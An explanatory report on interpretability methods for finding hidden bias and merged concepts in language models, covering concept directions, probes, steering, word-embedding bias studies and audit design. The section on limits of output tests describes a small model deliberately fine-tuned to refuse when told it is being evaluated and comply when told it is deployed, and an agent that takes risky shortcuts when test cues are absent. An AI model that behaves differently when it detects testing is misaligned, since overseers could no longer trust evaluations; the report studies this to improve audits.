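# Detecting hidden bias and merged concepts inside language models

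## Background: hidden states, concept directions and merged concepts

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Developers mostly judge such a model with output tests, which look only at what it writes or does. They ask it questions, score the answers, and deliberately try to provoke bad ones (red-teaming). To produce an answer, the model computes a very large number of intermediate values, which researchers can record and examine directly. They do so because a model may pass every item in an output test and still have an internal association or confusion that none of the items revealed.

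This report covers two faults in language models' internal representations. In representational bias, an attribute that should not matter to a task, such as an applicant's race, changes how the model represents the applicant. In concept merging, two concepts that should be distinct share a representation, wholly or in part, so changing one also changes the other. Researchers more often call merging "conflation" or "entanglement".

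### How text becomes hidden states

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, its embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these lists up through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token's position to another's, and a small network called an MLP then transforms what has arrived at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the list of numbers it receives; each adds its result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, write the step (leaving out some rescaling) as

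$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the list after attention has made its addition. The list $h_\ell$ for one token at one layer is a hidden state. The running total that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream.

The word "bank" has the same embedding in "they fished from the river bank" and "they opened an account at the bank". Attention then brings in information from the earlier words, "river" in one sentence and "account" in the other, and the two hidden states for "bank" move apart as the layers add to them. The layers therefore have to build the separation between the two senses.

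### Reading a concept as a direction

A hidden state of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Reading the numbers one at a time reveals little, because a single unit of the network often responds to several unrelated concepts. (Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information recognisable across contexts, such as "a dog" or "words of praise".) Researchers therefore usually start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that how far a hidden state lies along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. One hidden state has a value along thousands of directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a state that scores high on "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps on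 "Matterhorn".

Barez and colleagues find support for the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which covers only some concepts, and substantial evidence against the strong form, which covers all of them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name is misleading because it covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* that context shifts each concept in its own way. A single direction is therefore best thought of as a useful approximation.

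The simplest way to find a concept direction is a difference in means: average the hidden states of examples that have the concept, average those of examples that lack it, and subtract. An invented case with two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose that two blunt requests, "send the file" and "close the door", have the hidden states (0, 4) and (4, 0), and that their polite versions have (3, 8) and (7, 4). The polite average is (5, 6) and the blunt average is (2, 2), so the politeness direction is

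$$v = (5, 6) - (2, 2) = (3, 4).$$

Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8). Projecting a hidden state onto this direction means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The polite request at (3, 8) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.2, and the other polite request scores 7.4. The blunt ones score 3.2 and 2.4. A new request at (4, 5) would score 6.4, which is nearer the polite average of 7.8 than the blunt average of 2.8. The projection separates the polite requests from the blunt ones, which neither of the two original numbers does cleanly. The second number, for example, is 4 for one polite request and one blunt one.

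*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) applies the same subtraction to real models, using hidden states at the last token before the model gives its answer. It sorts the examples by the label the model predicted, so the "valid" direction tracks what the model treats as valid, whether or not the argument is valid.

### Tools for measuring and intervening

Another way to find a concept's direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled hidden states how much weight to put on each number to predict the label. The probe uses whichever weights predict best, so its direction for a concept can differ from the difference in means, which uses only the two averages.

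Researchers often score either one by its AUC, the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the toy case, the projection has an AUC of 1, while the first number alone has 0.75 because it puts one of the four polite–blunt pairs in the wrong order.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

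It runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical).

A probe only reads hidden states, so it may succeed on information that the model never uses. Researchers find out what the model does use by changing the hidden states during a run. Steering adds a concept direction to them to see whether the output changes. For example, adding (3, 4) to the blunt "send the file" at (0, 4) moves it to (3, 8), the position of the polite version. Ablation removes a direction to see what the model loses. Without the politeness direction, the blunt and polite versions of "send the file" both land on (−1.92, 1.44), so no later layer could distinguish them. Activation patching replaces hidden states in one run with those from another, then continues the computation. If the output moves towards the other run's answer, the states that were swapped in carried something that influences that answer.

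These tools also supply the main evidence that concepts have directions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists successful steering, successful linear probes, and consistent differences between pairs that vary in one concept. The toy requests fit perfectly because their numbers were chosen to make them fit, but the differences between real pairs are only roughly parallel.

### When a difference counts as bias

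Suppose two job applications are identical except for the applicants' names, which suggest different races. The model's hidden states will differ, and they should, because the model has to use the right name in its reply. The difference is representational bias only if the name changes a representation that the task depends on and that the name should not affect, such as that of "qualified". Someone has to decide beforehand which attributes are irrelevant to each task, because measuring the model cannot settle that.

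### What it means for concepts to merge

The simplest case of merging is a pair of directions that overlap. If formality had the direction (4, 3) in the toy space, its cosine similarity with politeness would be 0.96, and steering a request towards politeness by 5 units would also raise its formality reading by 4.8. If formality had the direction (4, −3) instead, the same steering would leave its reading unchanged. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) states as an ideal that two concepts should have roughly perpendicular directions if intervening on one does not affect the other, provided angles are measured in a suitable way. Logical validity and plausibility are a documented case of overlap.

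A model can also merge two senses of a single word. If its layers fail to distinguish "river bank" from "savings bank", both senses share one representation, and anything the model associates with one carries over to the other. Older word embeddings all had this fault because they gave each word one fixed list of numbers, regardless of the sentence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) lists "ring", "lie", "spring" and "leaves" among the words that such embeddings cannot resolve. A transformer can separate the senses, so merging them is a failure of the particular model.

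A model can also fail to learn a distinction at all. If its training text used "mass" and "weight" interchangeably, nothing in training would push the model to separate them, and a researcher looking for the direction from one to the other would find nothing stable. A missing distinction is harder to establish than overlap, where there are two directions to compare. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may score low because it is too simple for the way the model encodes the property, so a failed search is weak evidence that the distinction is absent.

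In all these cases, merging is a matter of degree. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) accordingly measures how fully a region of the space captures a concept and how free that region is of other concepts. Overlap is a fault only when the task needs the concepts kept apart. Politeness and formality, for example, do go together in ordinary language, and perfectly perpendicular directions for them would not reflect that relationship.

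Merging is easy to confuse with superposition, the hypothesis that models store many more features than their hidden states have dimensions. This is possible because a space of thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions, for example, typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Under superposition, concepts share the same numbers but have nearly perpendicular directions, so a projection can still read each concept with little interference, whereas merged concepts share the same direction. Superposition predicts that a single unit may respond to both "dog" and "tax", so such a unit is not evidence that the model has merged the two concepts.

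### Origins in word embeddings

The idea of finding social bias in geometry comes from the older, fixed embeddings. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional vectors that the word2vec algorithm had learned from Google News articles. Subtracting vectors produced reasonable analogies (man is to king as woman is to queen) but also the one in the title. To find a gender direction, they took the differences within ten word pairs, such as she–he and daughter–son, and kept the single direction that accounted for most of the variation among them. Relying on one pair would have been risky because these embeddings combine all of a word's senses in one vector. For example, "man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", is also a verb applied to regulations.

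They then projected occupations onto the she–he direction. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" fell at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "captain" towards the "he" end. The positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. They also correlated at 0.81 with positions in an embedding built by another method from web text, so the pattern was not specific to one newspaper corpus. The extremes are more informative than the average lean, which was modest. Across 327 occupations, the mean absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for random vectors in 300 dimensions.

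Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured bias without using a gender direction. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to infer people's associations from how fast they pair words. Their Word Embedding Association Test replaces reaction time with the similarity of word vectors. It measures whether one set of target words is closer to one of two sets of attribute words than a second set of targets is. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) gives male and female names as typical targets, with pleasant words (health, love) and unpleasant ones (war, death) as attributes. In the 2017 results, flowers were more closely associated with pleasant words than insects were, European-American names more than African-American ones, and male names were closer to career words than female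 names were. According to Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post by one of the three researchers, an occupation word's closeness to feminine words also predicted the share of women in that occupation, across 50 US occupations.

The two groups drew opposite conclusions about what to do. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to repair the representation by setting the gender projection of every neutral word to zero, which is ablation applied to a dictionary of word vectors. They left words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", unchanged. The Princeton group replied in their post that these associations are part of what words mean, so removing them damages meaning, and that a separate component should control how a system acts on them. If they are right, a biased association inside a model is tolerable as long as something reliably keeps it from affecting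 decisions.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, then showed that the repair was less effective than it seemed. They took the 1,000 words that leaned most strongly male or female before the repair and used a standard algorithm to sort their repaired vectors into two clusters, without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender lean with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the repair. They also trained a classifier on the repaired vectors of 1,000 words, and it predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. For example, "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", even though it was no longer closer to "she" than to "he".

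Some of this clustering may reflect subject matter more than gender. The strongly male words included "teammates", "knee surgery" and "training camp", and sports words would cluster together in any embedding. The difference hardly matters for a system that screens CVs, because any cluster that tracks gender can act as a proxy for it. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it, so a word with zero projection onto that direction can still carry a good deal of bias. Their classifier was also nonlinear, so it could use patterns that no single direction captures.

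Researchers now apply the methods once used on word2vec vectors to large models. One team subtracted the average hidden state on requests a chat model answers from the average on requests it refuses, and Barez and colleagues report that adding or removing the resulting direction strongly changes whether the model refuses. Hu and colleagues measured how context moves concepts in 23 models of up to 32 billion parameters. These methods are harder to apply to a transformer because it produces a new vector for "nurse" in every sentence, layer and position, whereas word2vec had only one. Researchers must therefore choose which vector to use before they can measure where "nurse" lies along a direction.

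## What output tests can and cannot rule out

Asking a model questions is easier than recording its hidden states, so it helps to know first what the answers alone can show. A model that passes an output test answered those prompts acceptably under the settings the testers used. If the testers drew the prompts at random from real use, they can also estimate an upper limit on the model's failure rate in that use. With no failures in 3,000 prompts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. This is a substantial finding, although a service that handles a million prompts a day could still fail a thousand times a day at that rate.

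Suppose testers swap the names on 500 job applications and a model's hiring decisions never change. The model might still treat the same names differently when it screens tenants, which nobody tested. It might have answered evenly because swapping names is a familiar test for bias and it recognised the test from something in the prompts. Or it might represent one group's applicants as slightly less qualified, but every applicant in the set was so clearly strong or weak that the difference never changed a decision. Testing more applications of the same kind would not expose a model that recognises the test, and even testing every possible application would not show how the model reaches its answers.

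### Why a finite test leaves rivals standing

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a theorem about part of this problem. The theorem is about whether a model follows its intended norms in general, but the argument applies equally well to bias. A hypothesis $\theta$ specifies how the model would reply in every possible exchange. A test $E$ covers a finite set of exchanges, $\mathcal{H}_E$. The model may also detect a cue $z$, anything that correlates with being tested, such as a standard safety preamble.

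The theorem has three assumptions. The tester sees behaviour only on $\mathcal{H}_E$. The hypotheses under consideration include some in which the replies depend on $z$. And two of the hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, agree on everything in $\mathcal{H}_E$ but differ somewhere outside it. For a particular exchange of $n$ prompts and replies, the probability that the test produces it is then

$$\Pr(\text{exchange} \mid \theta) = \sum_{z} c(z)\; q_1 r_1(\theta, z) \times \cdots \times q_n r_n(\theta, z).$$

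Here $c(z)$ is the probability that the test gives off cue $z$, $q_k$ is the probability that the tester sends the $k$-th prompt given everything before it, and $r_k(\theta, z)$ is the probability that a model described by $\theta$ gives the $k$-th reply. The test sets the cue and prompt probabilities, so they are the same under both hypotheses, and the reply probabilities are the same by assumption. Every possible record therefore has the same probability under $\theta$ and $\theta'$, so no method of scoring the records can distinguish $\theta$ from $\theta'$ better than guessing.

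The proof depends almost entirely on its third assumption, that the two models agree on everything in the test, because this guarantees that they will look the same in the test. It holds whether a model recognises tests or just has an odd gap in its training. Recognition matters because it makes the problem persist. Testers can normally shrink a gap by adding prompts, but if every new prompt carries the same cue, they only collect more of the same behaviour.

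In a simulation from the same paper, two agents cross a grid that contains lava. Blue guardrails always line the bridge in the test layouts, but they appear only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, while the other takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are sparse. Over 100,000 runs, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time in testing and the other failed 0.008% of the time. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other failed 48% of the time.

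The theorem does not establish how likely such a rival is, and training might favour simpler models with no hidden switch. In response, Santos-Grueiro built a model with a switch by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples. It learnt to print a "refuse" label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and a "comply" label when told that it was deployed. It chose correctly on every new request. When those statements were reworded, it was right in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in two thirds of the 2,880 it printed neither label. It had learnt particular sentences more than the idea of being evaluated. Some models do represent internally that they are being tested, but this experiment shows only that a small model can hold a switch that someone deliberately trains into it.

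Testers can limit the damage by making tests look like real use. Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z; R)},$$

where $V$ is the largest difference, between testing and deployment, in how often any kind of reply occurs. $I(Z; R)$ is the information that everything the model can see carries about which of the two situations it is in. If that information is 0.005 nats, less than 1% of what would settle the matter, no kind of reply can be more than 10 percentage points commoner in deployment than in testing. Ten points is still a lot for a harmful reply, and stock benchmark questions probably reveal far more than that.

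The result limits only what anyone can infer from the prompts and replies of a finite test. A model with a switch has to compute something from the cue, so its hidden states may differ from those of a model without one even when the replies match. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes adding hidden states to the record, but does not claim that current tools are good enough to give guarantees. That caution is right, because the same proof would apply to two models whose hidden states also matched on every tested prompt. Internal evidence reduces the number of models consistent with the test, but may leave more than one.

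### Same picture, different network

Two networks can also agree on every input and still work differently. The absolute-value function, an example that Lehman and Stanley (2026) use in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, shows how. Let $r(x)$ be $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and compare

$$f(x) = k\,[\,r(x) + r(-x)\,], \qquad g(x) = a\,r(x) + b\,r(-x).$$

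With $k = a = b = 1$, both networks give $|x|$ for every $x$, so no output test can distinguish them until someone changes one of these numbers. Raising $k$ to 1.1 makes $f$ steeper on both sides because $f$ uses one stored slope for both. The second network, $g$, stores a separate slope for each side, so raising $a$ to 1.1 changes only the right side.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so drawing the whole picture amounts to testing every input. People evolved the first network's skull on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. The second network had the same architecture but started with random weights. The researchers trained it to copy the skull by stochastic gradient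 descent, the standard method of nudging weights to reduce error, and the two skulls look the same.

The two networks produce the same picture but differ internally. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network shows no sign of this symmetry until its output layer. The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, some weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while changing a weight in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The researchers selected which examples to print but published the results of every such test. They also varied the weights along random directions, in case the trained network was organized in a way that single weights did not reveal, and found the same contrast.

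They call the disorder a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should vary separately affect one another. Entanglement is close to concept merging. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce both fracture and entanglement, including in large language models.

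The evidence that language models use separate procedures for what should be one skill is thin. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. GPT-4o could replace the numbers at chosen positions in a list but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence. Kumar, Clune and colleagues interpret these failures as signs of separate procedures. That is possible, but three trials of each prompt cannot establish it, and the instruction conflicts with grammar in the word task but not in the number task. The researchers also acknowledge that enough varied data might unify a fractured skill. A network trained on one image of a skull can reproduce it without learning that skulls are symmetric, whereas a language model is trained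 on examples of addition in many settings.

Two papers from November 2026, which share authors with the original, add support from small networks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) took a network that produces a picture of a butterfly, trained a second network to compress its internal activity, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. The picture barely changed, but the first network's internals became more regular. They also tried the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, which reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual training steps. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a language model, though the transformer is still very different from one.

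Lehman and Stanley tested whether the internal difference has consequences. They repeatedly retrained networks on one part of their inputs, towards a variation and then back, and tested them on the remaining inputs. The well-organised networks forgot much less than conventionally trained ones that had started with equivalent outputs, though this advantage depended on the new data fitting the way the network was organised. Even so, two networks that pass the same output test can behave differently after further training, which matters for models that developers keep updating.

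### Bias that moves with the question

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that the format of a test affects how much bias it finds in language models. Models could pass explicit tests of social bias and still show implicit biases, much as people who sincerely endorse equality may still make biased associations. The paper used two measures: Word Association, which adapts the Implicit Association Test to prompts, and Relative Decision, which has the model make a related choice. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), a blog post on the preprint, gives an example of Word Association in which the model receives words such as "home", "marriage" and "management", and must write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. Models linked women with the home and men with the office, and "white"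 with positive words and "black" with negative ones. These associations also predicted the models' decisions, so they were not just an artifact of the word task.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, compared seven task formats on seven models, using about 45,000 prompts that covered nine kinds of bias, including caste and accent. Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts on which the model made the stereotypical choice, and they treat 0.5 as unbiased. They call the first two tasks below explicit because the model must choose openly between groups. They call long-form writing semi-explicit and the rest implicit.

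| Model | Decision | Plausibility | Long-form writing | Sentence completion | Fill in the blank | Continuation | Role assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Grok-4.1, non-reasoning | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
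| Grok-4.1, reasoning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

The paper's scores do not support its main claim that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. Four of the seven models have higher average scores, meaning more stereotyping, on the explicit tasks. In the 0.43 gap that the abstract cites, GPT-5.4-mini also scores higher on the explicit task (1.00 for decisions) than on the implicit one (0.57 for sentence completion). Scores differ even more within each category. For example, the same model scores 1.00 on filling in blanks and 0.07 on assigning roles, both of which count as implicit.

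Some of the variation comes from how the tasks work. The continuation task offers three options, so random choice would score about 0.33, not 0.5. In the plausibility task, the sentence about the marginalised group always comes first, so a model that tends to pick the first sentence would look biased. The role-assignment prompt asks for an answer "based on common societal perceptions", so a model that gives a stereotypical answer may simply be following instructions. The score also leaves out refusals. GPT-5.4-mini scored a perfect 1.00 on decisions, but it refused 22.9% of the prompts.

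Wording also affects refusals. On fill-in-the-blank prompts about caste, models refused 8.7% of those with negative descriptions, such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with positive ones, such as "pure". An auditor who tested only negative descriptions would therefore judge the models more cautious than one who tested only positive ones. The results from Kumar, Gupta and colleagues suggest that the findings of an audit with a single format depend partly on that format.

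The scores also cannot show why a model passes one format and fails another, and the right repair depends on the reason. The model may detect that a question is about bias and suppress an answer it would otherwise give. Or it may fail to detect that a question involves race, for example by processing "black" only as a colour, so nothing triggers a more careful answer.

None of these findings required looking inside a model. Bai and colleagues stress that their measures use only observable behaviour and still expose biases that standard benchmarks miss. Better output tests may therefore be the best next step for many auditors, particularly since a biased decision, unlike a biased hidden state, is direct evidence of harm. But when a better test finds no bias, a format nobody has thought of yet might still find some, as the Julia-or-Ben format did. Hidden states can suggest which associations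 to test next, and output tests can then show whether those associations affect decisions.

### Who can look inside

Looking inside requires access that outside auditors often lack. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three kinds:

- With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
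- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some hidden states or the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens.
- White-box access covers the whole system, including all hidden states and the ability to fine-tune the model.

A linear probe or a difference in means requires at least grey-box access that includes hidden states from suitable layers. Token probabilities alone are not enough. For steering, ablation and activation patching, the auditor must also be able to change hidden states during a run.

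Developers of closed models often give outside evaluators only black-box access, and little time to use it. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the code's three standards to three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information would count as "best practice", so a developer could meet that standard without letting outsiders see the model's hidden states. Grey-box access with substantial information would count as "the state of the art", and white-box access with comprehensive information as "more innovative".

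Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. For example, token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and an evaluator who can fine-tune a model might learn how to get round its safeguards. One compromise is an interface that lets evaluators run approved internal analyses on the developer's machines without receiving the weights. Without such an interface, outsiders can apply internal methods only to models with public weights, such as GPT-OSS-120B. Finding a merged concept in one of those models is a reason to look for the same fault in a closed model, but checking for it requires access to the closed model's hidden states.

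## Choosing the inputs and reading the hidden states

An auditor who can record hidden states must still choose which texts to run through the model. The choice matters because a probe will use any difference between its two groups of texts, including unintended ones. The auditor must also name the concept in advance. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, counts this as a limitation because it restricts researchers to properties they already expect to matter.

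### Matched and crossed texts

Suppose the concept is whether an applicant is qualified to work as a nurse. The auditor writes pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant has a nursing licence. The difference in means over such pairs equals the average difference within pairs. Whatever the two texts share therefore cancels out, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

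Matching fails if a second concept changes along with the first. Suppose the licensed applicants also write more confidently. In a toy hidden state of two numbers, let a licence add (6, 0) and confident writing add (0, 8). The difference in means is (6, 8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the confidence direction. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model merges qualification with confidence, when the two only occurred together in the texts.

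To prevent this, the auditor crosses the two concepts by writing equal numbers of confident and hesitant applications for both licensed and unlicensed applicants. Confidence then adds the same amount to both averages, and the difference between them is (6, 0), perpendicular to the confidence direction. If the model had really merged the concepts, the overlap would remain after crossing. For example, if a licence itself added (6, 3), the cosine with the confidence direction would still be about 0.45.

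This problem has come up with truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier work in which a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements depended both on whether a statement was true and on whether it was negated. Adding negated statements separated the two.

### Truth or the model's verdict

A label can record whether a statement is true or whether the model treats it as true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". This is false, but the researcher does not know whether the model treats it as false. A probe trained on truth labels may therefore reflect the researcher's labelling more than what the model treats as true.

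Using the model's verdicts as labels avoids that problem, but any bias in the verdicts becomes part of the direction. If a model accepts more applicants from one group, the direction from "rejected" to "accepted" will partly be a direction between groups. This is useful for an auditor who wants to know what correlates with the model's decisions, but measuring how far a name shifts the hidden state along the "qualified" direction requires labels based on the applicants' actual qualifications, so that the direction doesn't already include the effect of the name.

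If the model answers every training example correctly, labels for the truth and labels for the model's output are identical, and the probe could be tracking either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tested probes trained only on truthful contexts in a game where the model also had to deceive. The probes tracked the correct answer at middle layers, but their readings inverted at later layers. The training texts therefore need to include cases where the truth and the model's output differ.

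Verdict labels also work only if the model gives each verdict often enough. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would choose a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical one or "unknown". On one benchmark of ambiguous questions about gender, Qwen2.5-32B chose "unknown" 99.89% of the time, so a probe that always guessed "unknown" would have looked almost perfect. The researchers excluded those probes.

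### Choosing a token and a layer

These models process text from left to right, so a hidden state reflects only its own token and earlier ones. A state recorded before the application mentions a licence cannot represent the licence. At the applicant's name, the states for the two texts will differ simply because the names do. To find out whether the name affects "qualified", the auditor needs the state at a later token that both texts share, such as the last one before the answer.

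Early layers stay closer to the particular words in the input. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained a probe on 160 questions about everyday stories to read which way a causal relation ran, then tested it on questions that used nonsense words. The probe scored 0.843 and 0.913 on two sets of these questions, while probes trained on the nonsense questions themselves scored 0.981 and 0.988. The paper interprets this to mean that early and middle layers encoded the content of each story, whereas by layer 24 the probe's direction encoded only the relation.

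A concept's direction also changes from layer to layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computed difference-in-means directions for 17 concepts in 29 base models. Within the stretch of layers where a concept formed, the first and last directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have left it at about 0.970. Directions taken after this stretch did better than those taken at the layer where the two groups were furthest apart in 341 of 493 cases. But they did better than directions from control layers at matching depth in only 263 cases, which is close to chance. Taking the direction after the layer of greatest separation therefore seems to help, but no particular later layer stands out.

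*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) found that all the concept directions turned together, by about 29° per layer. A rotation fitted to ordinary tokens accounted for 93% of the variation in the next layer's concept directions, while assuming no movement accounted for 76%. If other models behave similarly, the angle between two concepts can stay the same while both directions turn. An auditor can then compare two concepts within one layer, but should estimate both directions again at each layer. Reporting the best score across all layers also inflates the result, unless the auditor chooses the layer on one set of texts and measures the score on another.

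### Difference in means or a trained probe

Logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, needs more examples than difference in means and can pick up more incidental patterns in the training texts. It also looks for the direction that best separates the two groups of texts, whereas difference in means uses the direction from one group's average hidden state to the other's.

Suppose a toy hidden state has two numbers. A licence adds only to the first, while the length of the application adds equally to both. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the effect of length, so a well-trained probe would learn roughly the direction (1, −1), even though a licence never changes the second number. On crossed texts, difference in means gives (1, 0), the direction in which a licence moves the state. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls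 the probe's kind of direction a filter and the difference-in-means kind a pattern, and argues for using the pattern to specify a concept.

The choice matters for measuring merging. Length has the direction (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the pattern and 0 with the filter. An auditor who used the probe's direction would therefore miss the overlap, because the probe had learnt to avoid it. (Some concepts need several directions, which subspace methods such as LEACE handle together.)

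Difference in means can also transfer better to unfamiliar writing styles. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained both methods on textbook-style medical questions in four models. Difference in means had a higher AUC on clinical notes written in shorthand, by 0.070 on average, but the two were close in every other style.

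### Putting a hidden state into words

Both methods can find only concepts that the auditor has labelled. An alternative is to have a model describe a hidden state in ordinary language. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) record a hidden state in one run and transform it if necessary. They then run a model on a prompt such as "Tell me facts about X", replace the state at "X" with the recorded one, and let the model continue. When they did this at successive layers for the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression before reaching Alexander. The method can thus show how a model resolves, over successive layers, which "Great" the text refers to.

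Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, similarly insert the hidden state into a prompt, in place of a message that the model is asked to repeat or summarise. They also measure how much the inserted state raises the probability of each word in the description, which helps identify words the model would have added anyway.

Neither SelfIE nor Patchscopes needs labelled examples, but the auditor must be able to insert hidden states into the model as it runs. Both methods assume that a state from one layer keeps its meaning at another. The rotation between layers is some reason to doubt this. Even so, SelfIE matched a linear probe trained on 100 examples at tracking the state of objects in text-based games, and Patchscopes beat probes significantly on six of twelve factual and commonsense tasks.

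It is harder to tell where the information in a description came from. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the second run can add information that the hidden state did not contain. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of the questions correctly when given the original text and the question but no hidden state, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. They also found that when the describing model contained facts that the inspected model lacked, its descriptions tended to include them.

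A readout can also miss information that is in the hidden states. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) looked for an object's name in the hidden states of three small models that had read a description of the object. A Patchscopes-style readout performed near chance, but a similarity measure and activation patching both found information about the name. A readout's description of a hidden state is therefore a good source of hypotheses to test with labelled texts, but weak evidence by itself.

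### A perfect score for the wrong reason

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, in the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Both prompts in each pair set the same task, but the neutral version began with advice to think carefully and rely on objective facts. At layer 40, linear probes told the two versions apart with 100% accuracy for all 30 types of judgement bias.

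The probes had learnt to detect the advice in the neutral prompts, and the usual checks did not reveal this. The probes still worked on held-out pairs because the held-out neutral prompts had the same kind of advice. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers shuffled the labels, but this shows only that the groups differ in some way.

Huang and colleagues noticed that accuracy was already above 99% at layer 0. They say this layer holds only token embeddings, but the two judgement prompts end in the same token, so accuracy from embeddings alone would have been 50%. The states must already have included some attention. A little attention could pick up an opening sentence but could hardly represent 30 kinds of biased reasoning. The identical scores were also suspicious, because such different biases should not all be equally easy to read.

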